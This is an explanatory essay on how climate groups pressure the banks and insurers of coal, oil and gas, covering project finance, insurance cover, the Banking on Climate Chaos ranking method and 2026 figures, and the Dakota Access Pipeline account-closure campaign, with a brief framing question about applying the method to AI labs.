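# Climate campaigns against the banks and insurers of coal, oil and gas, and whether the method would work on AI labs

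## How fossil fuel companies depend on banks and insurers

Since about 2015, environmental groups have campaigned against the banks, insurers and investors that serve coal, oil and gas companies. They want these firms to adopt exclusion policies, which are published rules against serving certain projects or companies. Many of the early campaigns concerned thermal coal, which power stations burn for electricity or heat (steelmakers use a different grade, metallurgical coal). The groups focused much of their effort on expansion, meaning new mines, wells, pipelines, terminals and plants, because a coal plant that opens now may run for decades. They rank lenders by how much money they supply, file proposals at annual meetings and urge customers to close their accounts. Many large banks and insurers adopted exclusion policies, at least on paper, but some retreated when politicians in the United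 States attacked the policies. In 2026 activists put similar pressure on the banks and investors behind the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

Whether the method could work on AI companies depends on why it worked or failed on coal companies. That depends on how coal companies get money and insurance, and on who can refuse to provide them.

### A coal plant from plan to operation

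Suppose a utility and a trading company want to build a 1,000-megawatt thermal coal plant that would cost $2 billion. Bankers call the two companies the plant's sponsors. The capacity and cost are close to those of a real project, the expansion of the Cirebon plant in Indonesia, whose financing Project Finance International (2018) described.

The sponsors of a coal plant, such as a utility, can pay for it in two ways. In corporate finance, the utility borrows in its own name, and its lenders can claim against everything it owns. In project finance, the sponsors set up a new company that owns only the plant, borrows the money and repays it from the plant's income. If the plant fails, the lenders can normally recover only what the plant is worth. Project finance usually costs more, according to *Project Documentation* (Miller, Lin and Wang, 2002), a law firm's guide to such deals, so sponsors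 with large balance sheets often prefer to borrow in their own name. This matters to campaigners because a bank that refuses project finance for a coal plant can still lend to the utility, which can then spend the money on the plant.

Suppose the sponsors choose project finance. They put in $400 million of their own money as equity, which buys ownership and earns a return only after the lenders have been paid. The other $1.6 billion is debt. *International finance for coal-fired power plants* (Baruya, 2017), a primer from the IEA Clean Coal Centre, describes this 80:20 split as typical because debt is often cheaper than equity.

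The sponsors' own boards can say no at this point, as can any investors they ask to buy new shares. Lenders also influence how much the sponsors must put in. When Tata Power, an Indian utility, planned a coal plant costing more than $4 billion, it wanted to borrow 80% of the money and put in 20% itself. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, told it that this was "really not bankable", according to IJGlobal, a trade publication on infrastructure finance. Tata Power had to raise its share to 25%. For the first Cirebon plant, *Cirebon 1 (660MW)*, by the campaign group Market Forces, gives a split of 70% debt and 30% equity.

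Few banks would lend $1.6 billion to one power station, so the sponsors seek a syndicated loan, which several banks share and one or a few of them arrange. Prospective lenders receive a description of the plant and its risks and a sheet of proposed terms. Each bank then investigates and decides for itself whether to lend. A single refusal may have little effect if the other banks each take a slightly larger share. An arranger's refusal probably does more damage to the project because, as Baruya notes, the presence of a large international bank encourages others to join.

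Public lenders can also refuse to finance fossil fuel projects. Export credit agencies are government bodies that help foreign customers buy equipment from the agency's home country. In the Cirebon expansion, Japanese and South Korean agencies lent directly and also insured or guaranteed the loans of four commercial banks (ING, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ), which would otherwise have carried far more of the risk. But commercial banks supply most of the money for coal. Baruya estimated that the world's coal power plants, mines and related transport took $152 billion in 2014, of which the 20 largest commercial banks provided about $99 billion and public agencies about $9 billion.

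Once banks have signed a loan, they must pay it out as construction proceeds, provided that the project company meets the conditions in the contract. A later decision to stop financing coal does not release them. ING announced in December 2017 that it would cut its exposure to coal power to "close to zero by 2025". The announcement came too late to keep it out of the Cirebon plant, because it had finalized its loan a little more than a month earlier, as IJGlobal's *Road to hell paved with burning coal…* pointed out.

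### Insurance cover

Before they release any money, the lenders want to see insurance cover, an insurer's promise to pay for specified losses of a mine, plant or company. *A Guide to Insurance for Project Finance Transactions*, from the Dutch development bank FMO, sets out what lenders expect. During construction, the project company needs cover for physical damage, materials in transit, profits lost through delay and injury to third parties. Once the plant is running, the company needs cover for breakdowns, interrupted business, third-party claims and political violence. National law usually requires some cover too, such as compensation for injured workers.

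One local insurer could not pay for the loss of a $2 billion plant, so it buys reinsurance, in which another company takes on part of the risk in return for part of the premium. Some governments require projects to insure with domestic companies, but these companies are likely to reinsure abroad. Lenders sometimes cap the share of the risk that a local insurer may keep, according to the World Bank's *Insurance Checklist*. A reinsurer in London can therefore refuse to cover a plant in Java without having dealt with its owners.

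Insurers also decide whether to support a project far more often than banks do. A project loan runs for many years, but the project company can generally buy insurance only one year at a time. If the cover lapses, the lenders may be able to stop paying out the loan and demand repayment. Miller and colleagues observe that lenders resist giving the borrower time to repair such a lapse, because the damage is "serious and immediate". The World Bank advises borrowers to promise only insurance that is available, so that a general withdrawal by insurers does not put them in default. Where the contract has that clause, the loan terms may not stop an uninsured plant from operating.

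In the United States, an applicant for a surface coal mining permit must show a certificate of liability insurance and keep the policy in force for the life of the permit, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Terms and conditions for liability insurance*. The insurer must tell the regulator if it ends or does not renew the policy. *Insurers' Carbon Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2026), a study of 456 American coal mines, found that roughly 90% of the policies lasted one year, and concluded that insurers in effect determine whether a mine may operate.

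"The weak spot of the fossil fuel industry is insurance," an Extinction Rebellion activist said in Inside Climate News' *To End the Fossil Fuel Era, Activists in London Target the Insurance Industry*. A mine or a project-financed plant can indeed hardly do without insurance, but it does not need any particular insurer. The federal minimum cover for a surface mine is only $500,000 a year in total, which quite small insurers can provide, though state regulators set their own minimums as well. A mine may also insure itself if it meets state requirements, although Carradori and colleagues found fewer than 20 self-insurance certificates. The mines in their study had about four insurers each at any one time.

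### Bonds and refinancing

Once the plant is open and selling electricity, the project company has to pay back its loan. Banks tend to lend for shorter periods than a power plant takes to pay for itself. If $1 billion is still outstanding when the loan falls due in its seventh year, the project company must refinance, which means borrowing again to pay off the old debt.

It could ask for another syndicated loan or issue a bond, a debt divided into pieces that investors, typically pension funds and insurance companies, can buy and sell. The issuer promises to pay interest and, on fixed dates, to repay the sum borrowed to whoever then holds the bond. Miller and colleagues describe bond investors as the least demanding about control and the most willing to lend for long periods, but also as fickle, because they may suddenly decline a project at any price.

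A bank normally stands between the issuer and these investors. In securities underwriting, it buys a company's new bonds or shares and resells them, or places them with investors, for a fee. It may end up owning none of them, so a bank can raise a great deal of money for coal while having very little coal lending on its own books. Campaigners therefore count both loans to coal, oil and gas companies and the bond and share issues that banks arrange for them. They call the total fossil fuel financing, and it runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

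If the banks decline, the project company can turn to private credit, which is lending by investment funds with little public disclosure. These funds have no branches to picket and few household customers to lose. Even if nobody will refinance the debt, the plant does not have to close, because the lenders have a claim on it and usually on the project company's shares. They can take the plant over and sell it to an owner who has the money.

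### Selling shares and refusing loans

Many people first heard of these campaigns through calls for divestment, in which a university or pension fund sells its shares in coal, oil and gas companies. Suppose a university sells $10 million of the utility's shares. Another investor pays the university $10 million, and the utility neither gains nor loses money, because it received its money when it first issued the shares, perhaps decades ago. According to Progress in Political Economy, a blog by political economists in Sydney, money reaches the company only when investors buy new shares. The seller also gives up its vote at the annual meeting.

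The same blog gives a better argument for selling. If enough investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the share price falls and the company raises less from any new shares it issues. Its cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract money, goes up. According to Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, most estimates of this effect are small unless a very large part of the market takes part, though the size of the price effect is still in dispute. Coal, oil and gas companies also issue few new shares compared with what they borrow. A University of Cambridge report on divestment found that most new financing for fossil fuels comes from bank lending and bond issues.

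By contrast, if a bank turns down a $200 million share of the invented plant's syndicated loan, the sponsors are $200 million short until they find another lender, which they may well do, but it takes work. A bank that has dealt with a company for years knows things about it that a newcomer would have to find out, and Green and Vallee argue that this makes lenders harder to replace than shareholders. The same goes for refusing to buy a company's new bonds or to arrange their sale. Selling an old bond to another investor has the same weakness as selling an old share.

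### The campaigners' chain of reasoning

The case for pressing banks rests on four links:

1. Pressure changes a bank's policy.
2. The policy changes the bank's lending.
3. The borrower cannot replace the money.
4. The borrower then builds less or emits less.

A campaign loses some of its effect at each step between a bank's policy and a coal company's operations. For example, a bank that lends $400 million a year to coal companies might, under pressure, adopt a policy that halves that lending. If the borrowers find $150 million of the missing $200 million elsewhere, the campaign has cut their funding by $50 million. That cut may or may not close a mine or plant.

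A bank may ignore pressure, or it may adopt a coal policy that it wanted anyway because its coal business was shrinking. Green and Vallee found that a bank's size was the main predictor of a coal policy, and that the make-up of its coal lending did not predict how strict the policy was. This is consistent with big, familiar banks feeling the most pressure, though big banks also differ from small ones in many other ways.

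A bank can also keep lending after it publishes a policy. Green and Vallee cite a study by Haushalter and colleagues of banks that promised to stop financing mountaintop removal, in which miners blast away a summit to reach the coal. The study found no sign that these banks lent less to the companies that used this method.

Substitution is the replacement of a lender, insurer or investor that leaves with another that stays. Operation Choke Point, a programme of the US Department of Justice, pressed banks to drop payday lenders and similar businesses, and Sachdeva and colleagues found that the affected businesses replaced all of the lost credit. Green and Vallee attribute the difference from coal to the fact that only a small set of banks were pressed.

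A company can lose a lender for good and carry on much as before if its own profits cover what it wants to build. Green and Vallee cite a study in which banks that had joined a climate-target scheme restricted credit to their borrowers, but this had no effect on emissions. In another study, companies under environmental pressure sold their polluting plants, which kept polluting under new owners.

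Losing bank finance should affect coal companies most, because mines and coal plants need a lot of capital and get most of their debt through banks. Green and Vallee report that coal firms tied to banks with strict policies borrowed less and retired more plants. Losing insurance affects companies in the same way, except that a mine or plant cannot use its own profits, however large, to make up for missing cover unless a regulator or lender lets it insure itself.

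### The campaign groups

Seven organisations do much of this work, and they often publish together:

- Insure Our Future is an international network that wants insurers to stop covering new coal, oil and gas projects at once and to phase out support for existing ones. It also scores large insurers on their policies.
- Stop the Money Pipeline, a mainly American coalition, campaigns against banks, asset managers and insurers together. Its insurance targets include Chubb, AIG and Liberty Mutual.
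- ShareAction, in London, organises investors to put climate proposals to a vote at the annual meetings of banks.
- Reclaim Finance, in Paris, grades the exclusion policies of financial firms. Green and Vallee built their measures of bank policy with its help.
- Urgewald, a German group, compiles the Global Coal Exit List, a database of coal companies that banks and investors use to decide whom to exclude.
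- BankTrack, in the Netherlands, follows individual projects and names the banks behind them.
- Rainforest Action Network, in San Francisco, leads the coalition behind *Banking on Climate Chaos*, the annual report that ranks the world's largest banks by their fossil fuel financing.

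## How the Banking on Climate Chaos reports rank banks

Campaigners need to know how much coal, oil and gas a bank finances before they can press it to stop, but banks seldom disclose their share of a deal. *Banking on Climate Chaos*, a ranking by eight groups including Rainforest Action Network, BankTrack, Reclaim Finance and Urgewald, therefore estimates these shares. Its 17th edition came out in June 2026. The ranking is a fairly good guide to which banks serve these companies most, though its yearly total is much less reliable for judging whether banks are pulling out.

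### Which banks, companies and deals count

For 2026, the coalition chose the world's 65 largest banks by assets, after leaving out two Japanese banks that do almost no business of this kind, according to Banking on Climate Chaos' *Research Methodology FAQ* (2026). Drawing largely on Urgewald's databases, it then listed about 2,900 companies that extract, transport, trade, store or burn coal, oil or gas, and looked up their deals in data from commercial providers such as Bloomberg and Dealogic. Loans make up about 57% of the financing in its wider database of some 2,000 banks, bond issues 41% and share issues most of the rest.

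The reports count a deal in the year the banks sign it. They exclude shares and bonds that a bank's fund managers own, as well as deals with a green label. They normally include "sustainability-linked" loans and bonds, because the terms often let the borrower spend the money on fossil fuels.

Many of the borrowers also have businesses outside fossil fuels. If a utility earns 60% of its revenue from coal and gas power, the coalition counts 60% of each deal, so a $1 billion loan becomes $600 million of fossil fuel financing. That figure is too high if the utility builds a wind farm with the money and nobody labels the loan green, and too low if it builds a gas plant. The coalition can rarely do better, because banks mostly lend to companies without tying the money to a project. Only 4.2% of the deals in 2025 were purely project finance, according to Banking on Climate Chaos (2026).

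### One loan under two rules

Suppose this utility borrows its $1 billion through a syndicated loan from seven banks, two of which arrange it. Up to 2023 the coalition relied on Bloomberg's figures, which split a deal's value among the lead banks only (Banking on Climate Chaos, *Methodology FAQ*, 2023). With an equal split, each arranger is credited with $500 million, or $300 million after scaling to the utility's fossil fuel business. The other five banks are credited with nothing, although they lend much of the money.

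In its 2024 report the coalition began to credit every bank that contributes money to a deal, according to the Sierra Club (2024), one of its eight member groups. It uses a bank's actual contribution where the data providers report one. Otherwise it divides the deal by share of fees, so a bank that earned 3% of the fees is credited with 3% of the deal. For all other deals it uses a formula from the research consultancy Profundo.

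The formula starts with the number of other banks per arranger, which here is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. For a loan with a ratio between 1.5 and 3, the arrangers share 40% of the credit and the other banks 60%. Each arranger therefore gets $200 million and each of the others $120 million, before scaling. For a bond with the same seven banks, the arrangers would share 75%. After scaling, the results are:

| Credit per bank | Lead banks only | Loan, since 2024 | Bond, since 2024 |
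|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 arrangers | $300 million | $120 million | $225 million |
| Each of the 5 other banks | $0 | $72 million | $30 million |
| All 7 banks | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |

If a loan has more than three other banks per arranger, the arrangers' share shrinks further, to 0.693 divided by the square root of the number of other banks per arranger. With four other banks per arranger, it is about 35%. If there is less than one other bank for every three arrangers, all the banks get equal shares.

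The new rule moves credit from the banks that arrange deals to those that join them. It can also change the 65-bank total. If two of the five other banks are too small for the list, the new rule credits the 65 with $456 million of this loan, while the old rule credited them with the full $600 million.

Most of the amounts credited to banks are estimates. In the 2024 edition, the coalition knew the banks' contributions or fees for about 27% of deals and used the formula for the other 73%, according to Banking on Climate Chaos' *Methodology FAQ* (2024). Profundo had fitted the formula to deals with known contributions. Errors on individual deals may largely cancel out over hundreds of deals, but the total will be too high for a bank that habitually takes smaller shares than its peers. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimates, because the data providers' licences forbid the coalition to publish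 individual deals.

### How the coalition identifies expansion

The coalition counts a company as expanding if Urgewald's lists show at least one kind of new project, such as oil exploration, a coal mine extension, a pipeline, a gas terminal or a power plant. In the 2026 edition, 860 companies qualified, according to the Banking on Climate Chaos website.

The coalition then counts all of such a company's fossil fuel financing. If the invented utility plans one small gas plant, its whole $600 million goes into the expansion total, even if it spends the loan on repaying old debt. The expansion total therefore measures the fossil fuel financing of companies that are expanding, which is much more than the financing of the expansion itself. The count is this broad because counting project loans alone would miss general loans to a plant's owner.

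### The June 2026 edition

The 65 banks committed $906 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, almost 8% more than in 2024. Of this, $508 billion went to expanding companies, a rise of 27%. Since 2016, the first year after governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the total is $8.7 trillion. The five largest financiers in 2025 were:

| Bank | 2024 | 2025 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $51.7 billion | $58.2 billion | $248.5 billion |
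| Bank of America | $44.8 billion | $47.3 billion | $205.3 billion |
| Mitsubishi UFJ Financial (MUFG) | $38.8 billion | $47.0 billion | $211.3 billion |
| Mizuho Financial | $41.2 billion | $46.5 billion | $204.9 billion |
| Citigroup | $44.1 billion | $45.3 billion | $206.9 billion |

Big banks tend to rank higher on the list, and JPMorgan Chase is the biggest in the United States. Its fossil fuel financing in 2023 equalled 1.1% of its assets, compared with 1.9% at Mizuho and 2.6% at Truist, a much smaller American bank. A campaign that wants to reach the most money should target JPMorgan Chase, while one looking for the banks most dependent on fossil fuel financing might choose Truist or the Canadian bank CIBC.

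Expansion financing grew by $108 billion in 2025, but total financing grew by only $64 billion, so financing for companies without listed expansion plans must have fallen, from about $443 billion to $398 billion. Banks may have shifted towards companies with expansion plans, or existing borrowers may have announced new projects and been reclassified. The published totals do not separate the two.

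Pipelines and gas terminals accounted for much of the growth. Financing for companies expanding them rose from $139 billion to $255 billion, according to Rainforest Action Network's *Global banks financed fossil fuels with $8.7 trillion since the Paris Agreement* (2026). Venture Global, which exports liquefied gas from Louisiana, received $32.9 billion from all banks in the wider database, up from $4.5 billion a year earlier. Such companies typically finance terminals by borrowing against sales contracts of 15 to 20 years. Only five of the 65 banks rule out project finance for all new gas-export terminals.

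Twenty-six banks cut their financing, several of them European. BNP Paribas's fell by 28% to $10.0 billion, about half its 2021 figure. The French group BPCE cut its financing by 30%, UBS by 36% and Commerzbank by 41%, while La Banque Postale, which had committed only $90 million in 2024, committed nothing. But Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Standard Chartered increased their financing, and Santander's was almost twice as high in 2025 as in 2021. Across the wider database, European Union banks' share of the total fell from 12.0% in 2021 to 11.1% in 2025, while American banks' share rose from 28.3% to 32.2%.

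### The trend since 2016

The coalition writes that bank financing for fossil fuels "continues to rise". That is true of the last two years, but its yearly totals show no overall rise since 2021. They fell from $906 billion in 2021 to $804 billion in 2022 and $727 billion in 2023, then rose to $843 billion in 2024 and $906 billion in 2025. The cumulative chart shows about $4.5 trillion for 2016 to 2020, or $900 billion a year, slightly more than the average for the next five years.

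The coalition also does not adjust these figures for inflation. If prices rose by 4% a year, the $906 billion of 2025 would be worth about $775 billion in 2021 money. Leaving the figures unadjusted lets readers match them to news reports and company accounts, which is sensible enough for a ranking, but the coalition concedes that adjusted figures could allow a meaningful analysis of trends over longer periods.

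A worse mistake is to build a trend out of headlines from different years. The coalition recalculates the past for every edition. It finds new companies and adds their old deals, revises its estimates of how much of a company's business is fossil, and updates the list of banks. When one bank buys another, the buyer inherits the earlier deals, as UBS did with those of Credit Suisse. The ranking itself has also grown, from 35 banks in 2020 to 60 in 2021, as Rainforest Action Network's *History of Banking on Climate Chaos* recounts. The same years therefore carry different figures:

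| Period | Earlier edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019, all banks | $2.7 trillion (2020 edition, 35 banks) | about $3.7 trillion |
| 2016–2020, all banks | $3.8 trillion (2021 edition, 60 banks) | about $4.5 trillion |
| 2023, all banks | $706 billion (2024 edition, 60 banks) | $727 billion |
| 2024, all banks | $869 billion (2025 edition, 65 banks) | $843 billion |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2023 | $40.8 billion (2024 edition) | $40.4 billion |
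| JPMorgan Chase, 2024 | $53.5 billion (2025 edition) | $51.7 billion |

World Energy Data's *Banks have given almost $7tn to fossil fuel firms since Paris deal* reports the total for 2023, and Stone's *How the world's biggest banks increased fossil fuel financing to $869bn* reports the total for 2024. Comparing the two gives a rise of 23%, but the 2026 edition, which applies one method to both years, shows a rise of 16%. Similarly, comparing the new $906 billion with the old $869 billion gives growth of 4%, about half the like-for-like rate. JPMorgan Chase's own figures changed by only 1% to 3% between editions, so its place at the top does not depend on these revisions.

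### What a commitment measures

Revolving credit facilities, which let a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit, make up nearly 40% of the financing in the database. The coalition counts the full limit when the banks sign the agreement and again whenever they renew it. If the invented utility signs a $1 billion line in 2021, renews it in 2024 and never borrows from it, the line still adds $1.2 billion of fossil fuel financing to the five-year total.

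Some banks argue that credit lines should not count, because they are promises to lend that companies may never draw on. The coalition answers that a credit line gives a company with volatile income ready access to cash, and that each renewal supports its standing with other lenders. This is a fair defence of the figure as a record of what banks decide, but the figure is a poor measure of how much money reached mines and wells. The growth in 2025 came from term loans, which rose by $53 billion, and bond issues, which rose by $31 billion, while credit lines fell by $7 billion.

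Refinancing raises a similar problem. A company that replaces a $1 billion loan with a new one has no more money than before, yet the coalition counts both loans. Companies that borrow for short periods therefore weigh more in the total than those that borrow for long ones, and the total can jump in a year when many old debts fall due. Counting refinancing is still useful to a campaign, because the bank could have refused each time.

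The reports count bond issues the same way as loans, which overstates what a bank has at risk, since it sells the bonds to investors. Leaving bonds out would be worse, because a bank that switched from lending to selling bonds would appear to have withdrawn from fossil fuel finance. The 65 banks have shifted towards securities underwriting since 2022, and in 2025 their financing was split more evenly between bonds and loans.

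Energy prices also affect the totals. Oil traders need more credit when oil is expensive because each cargo costs more, which probably helps explain why financing for Vitol, one of the largest traders, rose from $15.0 billion in 2021 to $28.2 billion in 2022. High prices leave producers with more cash, however, so they can borrow less. Some of the fall in total financing in 2022 and 2023, when the invasion of Ukraine had pushed prices up, may therefore have nothing to do with banks' climate policies.

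The databases record few loans that a single bank makes on its own, and the coalition does not try to cover private credit or public lenders. It describes its figures as in many ways an undercount. A bigger problem for a campaign is that a bank can improve its ranking by making more of its loans alone, and the total can fall while companies borrow the same amount from private funds instead.

JPMorgan Chase has replied to the ranking that its own data are more accurate. In one sense they must be, since the bank knows what it put into each deal and the coalition usually has to estimate. The coalition answers that it would not need the formula if banks voluntarily reported their contributions. Before publication, it also sends each bank a list of the deals attributed to that bank and allows two weeks for objections. Better data would not end the part of the disagreement that is about definitions.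 A bank's balance sheet shows what borrowers owe on a given day, while the ranking adds up five years of commitments.

### The energy supply financing ratio

The energy supply financing ratio divides a bank's financing of sustainable power by its fossil fuel financing. It addresses the objection a bank can make that its large energy business includes a lot of clean energy. Reclaim Finance calculated the ratio for the same 65 banks in Banking on Business as Usual (2026), published in November. From 2021 to 2025, the banks put $2,497 billion into sustainable power supply, including grids and batteries, and $4,184 billion into fossil fuels, or 59 cents for every dollar of fossil fuel financing.

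European banks reached a ratio of 1.01 to 1, Japanese banks 0.52 to 1, and American and Canadian banks 0.32 to 1 each. Reclaim Finance compares these ratios with a target of 6 to 1 by 2030, taken from the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario, and a lower benchmark of 4 to 1 from the research firm BloombergNEF.

The ratio of sustainable power financing to fossil fuel financing rose from 0.52 in 2021 to 0.55 in 2022, 0.59 in 2023 and 2024, and 0.72 in 2025. Reclaim Finance calls this very limited progress and writes that both kinds of financing have returned to their 2021 levels. But its own numbers imply that sustainable power financing grew by more than a third, from about $470 billion in 2021 to $650 billion in 2025, since fossil fuel financing was $906 billion in both years.

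Some banks have begun to adopt the ratio, and Reclaim Finance finds them increasingly receptive to the 4 to 1 benchmark, especially in North America. But the ratio depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose a bank commits $20 billion to fossil fuels and $10 billion to wind, solar and grids, a ratio of 0.5. If it leaves out $5 billion for refineries and pipelines and adds $4 billion for other technologies it considers low-carbon, it can publish a ratio of 0.93 without changing its financing. BloombergNEF put the ratio for 2021 at 0.80, using its own set of banks and its own definition of low-carbon energy, while Reclaim Finance put it at 0.52. Reclaim Finance therefore wants banks to publish their method along with the ratio, and to include every type of financing and the whole fossil fuel supply chain.

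### Whether banks react to their rank

A ranking reduces thousands of deals to a list of names that a newspaper can print. Milman (2026) reported the 2026 edition's top five in the Guardian and added that Barclays, in eighth place, was the highest-ranked British bank. The list gives campaigners in each country a local target. It also helps them decide where to direct their effort, because twelve banks supplied 38.5% of the financing by all 2,000 banks in 2025.

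Banks pay attention to the ranking. About a third commented on their data or asked questions before the 2024 edition, and some contest the method in public. A bank may do this to protect its reputation without lending any less. JPMorgan Chase has ranked first for several years and increased its financing by 12.5% in 2025, when it also weakened its policies.

Banks join the list because of their size, not because of anything they did in coal or oil, so one way to look for an effect of the ranking is to follow the banks that join. Truist and the Singaporean bank DBS first appeared in May 2024. Truist's financing rose from $15.4 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025, while DBS's fell from $3.9 billion to $2.4 billion and then rose to $4.1 billion. Neither shows a lasting fall after its first appearance, though two banks are too few to prove much. Green and Vallee found that large banks were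 the most likely to adopt coal policies, but the ranking covers only large banks, so its effect is hard to separate from that of size.

The best evidence for the campaigners comes from two French banks, BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole. Lucie Pinson, the director of Reclaim Finance, argues that they cut their fossil fuel financing because they had restricted services to companies that develop new oil and gas fields, and that sustained public pressure can force such change. Both banks did cut their financing. Crédit Agricole's fell from $15.9 billion in 2021 to $11.0 billion in 2025. The coalition is more cautious about banks in general. It calls the correlation between policies and financing suggestive and accepts that establishing a cause needs further analysis. Even if Pinson is right about the two banks, their borrowers may have found financing elsewhere. Twenty-six banks cut their financing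 in 2025, but the total for all 65 rose.

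## Account closures and city divestment over the Dakota Access Pipeline

Banks that finance coal, oil and gas also hold deposits from households and cities, some of which object to how the banks use the money. In 2016 and 2017, opponents of the Dakota Access Pipeline urged these customers to close their accounts. Several city councils voted to leave Wells Fargo, and three banks sold their shares of the pipeline's loan. The sales did not reduce the loan, and the pipeline went into service in June 2017.

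### The loan and the state of construction

The Dakota Access Pipeline, a project led by the American company Energy Transfer Partners, carries crude oil 1,172 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, just north of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The tribe depends on the river for its water. It told the company of its objections in September 2014, according to *Social Cost and Material Loss* (Fredericks, Meaney and colleagues, 2020), a University of Colorado study of the conflict. Opponents set up a protest camp in April 2016, and in July the tribe sued the Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that had authorised the crossing.

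On August 2, 2016, the pipeline's owners announced a $2.5 billion syndicated loan from 17 banks. The pipeline and a second leg to Texas would together cost about $4.7 billion, according to MPR News' *Bakken Pipeline financing complete, share sold to pay debt* (2016). Citigroup, Mizuho, MUFG and Canada's TD lent $235 million each, and the other thirteen banks, including Wells Fargo, lent $120 million each, according to AidData's *ICBC contributes $120 million USD to the $2.5 billion USD syndicated loan*.

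Construction had already begun in May, according to LittleSis' *Who's Banking on the Dakota Access Pipeline?*, and Energy Transfer (2016) expected the loan to supply nearly all the capital still needed. The campaign group Food & Water Watch published its figures on the lenders in September, a month after the banks had signed. When the Obama administration paused the disputed section later that year, the project was about 70% complete.

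The campaign therefore came too late to stop the banks from agreeing to lend, but they had not yet paid out all the money. About $1.4 billion still depended on the easement, the government's permission to cross under the lake. The Corps refused the easement in December 2016 and granted it on February 8, 2017, after President Trump had ordered a faster decision. Rainforest Action Network's *RAN Statement on Final Loan Disbursements for Dakota Access Pipeline* (2017) warned that the banks could now release the money at any time. A week after the easement, Energy Transfer (2017) announced that the financing was complete.

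### What the account closures added up to

A coalition of protesters ran a website, Defund DAPL, where people reported how much they had withdrawn from banks financing the pipeline. Reported closures of personal accounts totaled $86.2 million. Fredericks and colleagues warn that nobody can fully verify the reports, and the website has since gone offline. Some people may have exaggerated, while others probably closed accounts without reporting it. Either way, the sum is small compared with Wells Fargo's $1.9 trillion in assets, at about $45 for every $1 million.

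The website also counted $4.3 billion from cities, almost all of it from three that voted to leave Wells Fargo. Most of that was not money on deposit:

| City | Sum counted as withdrawn | What the sum was |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | $3 billion | Money passing through the city's account in a year |
| Santa Monica | $1 billion | Annual transactions, including deposits and payments |
| Davis | $124 million | Money in the city's accounts |

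When a city closes its account, the bank loses the balance, not the total that passes through each year. Seattle's average daily balance was about $10 million, according to Wells Fargo's figures in The Seattle Times. HR&Advisors' *Public Bank Feasibility Study for the City of Seattle* (2018) explains that the city moved nearly all its remaining cash into its own investments each night, leaving about $3 million in the account. The City of Santa Monica's *City Council Moves to Divest from Wells Fargo* (2017) shows that Santa Monica's $1 billion was likewise a yearly flow. The city also held $4.6 million in Wells Fargo bonds. Only the figure for Davis appears to be a balance, judging by WRVO's report (2017).

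Even if the website's full $4.4 billion had been deposits, it would have equalled 0.23% of Wells Fargo's assets. It would have been under 0.5% of the bank's deposits even if deposits funded only half of those assets. Seattle and Davis together had about $135 million at stake, counting Seattle's actual balance rather than its yearly flow.

The city's business also earned the bank little. Wells Fargo charged Seattle between $150,000 and $200,000 a year in fees, according to HR&A Advisors. At an assumed interest rate of 3%, the bank's $120 million share of the pipeline loan would have earned $3.6 million a year. A bank comparing the two amounts would have kept the loan, unless it feared losing many more customers.

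Wells Fargo's deposits from state and local governments fell 11% in the year to March 2018, to $35 billion, according to American Banker's *Seattle finds breaking up with Wells Fargo is hard to do*. But American Banker attributes the moves against the bank by Chicago, Philadelphia, Illinois and California mostly to a different scandal, in which bank employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' knowledge. Seattle dropped the bank from a $100 million bond deal in October 2016 because of the fake accounts, and a draft ordinance by the City of Seattle (2016) cited both the accounts and the pipeline. The scandal may also help explain why the campaign fell so heavily on Wells Fargo, when four other banks had each lent almost twice as much to the project.

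### Seattle's search for another bank

Seattle's council voted 9–0 on February 7, 2017, not to renew the contract, which ran until the end of 2018, and to bar new investments in the bank's securities for at least three years. The same day, the Army told Congress that it would grant the easement.

Wells Fargo offered to release Seattle from the contract immediately, according to the Associated Press (2017). The mayor and two council leaders declined because finding a new bank would take time. State law left only a handful of banks eligible, and many of the largest had their own ties to the pipeline, according to SCC Insight's *City responds to Wells Fargo, passes on early termination of contract* (2017).

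In December 2017 Seattle asked for bids on its banking work, which it had split into five parts, including deposits, card services and coin counting, to attract smaller banks. Bank of America, KeyBank, U.S. Bank and Wells Fargo each bid for at least one part, but nobody bid for the deposits. In May 2018 the city extended Wells Fargo's contract by three years. "The reality is, none wanted to participate and bid for our services," the city's finance director said in KUOW's *Seattle wanted to break up with Wells Fargo* (2018).

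One obstacle was the city's own rule requiring the top federal rating for lending to poorer neighbourhoods. Only two banks in Washington state held that rating, both based in the rural east, though the finance director could waive the rule if no qualified bank applied. The work was also complicated, the fees were small, and banks had to put up collateral against public deposits. The campaigners of 350 Seattle thought that Wall Street banks feared being held to account by the city's residents (*We need a public bank*, 2018). The head of the state's bankers' association similarly spoke of the need to "weather the political storm of a very active city council".

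If that is right, the campaign's success in the council made it harder for the city to leave. A coal company that loses a lender can usually find another, but Seattle could not find another bank. The city also considered founding its own, but HR&A Advisors concluded that this would take years and cost more than staying. A household can leave much more easily, by moving to a credit union, but its deposits are much smaller.

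### Three banks sell their shares of the loan

ING announced the sale of its share on March 21, 2017. The Norwegian bank DNB followed five days later, and BNP Paribas in April. Each publicly expressed support for the tribe. Together they had lent $360 million, or 14% of the loan, on AidData's figures. (Fredericks and colleagues list $331 million for DNB alone, but with that figure the 17 shares would add up to $2.7 billion, more than the loan.)

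The sales took no money from the borrower, just as a university that sells its shares takes none from the company. If ING sold its $120 million claim to repayment for 98 cents on the dollar, it would receive $117.6 million and lose $2.4 million. The project company would still have the $120 million and would owe the same sum on the same date to the buyer. If part of a loan had not yet been paid out, the buyer would normally take over the duty to pay it. Fredericks and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the campaign, write that none of the sales "deprived ETP [Energy Transfer Partners] of valuable capital".

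ING did not leave the deal entirely either, because it kept some of the risk that the borrower would fail to repay. It said in a statement that selling allowed it to send a message in support of the tribe without breaching its contract. It did not name the buyer. The sale prices are also secret, but Fredericks and colleagues think all three banks probably sold at a loss. Losing money on the deal might make a bank more careful about the next one.

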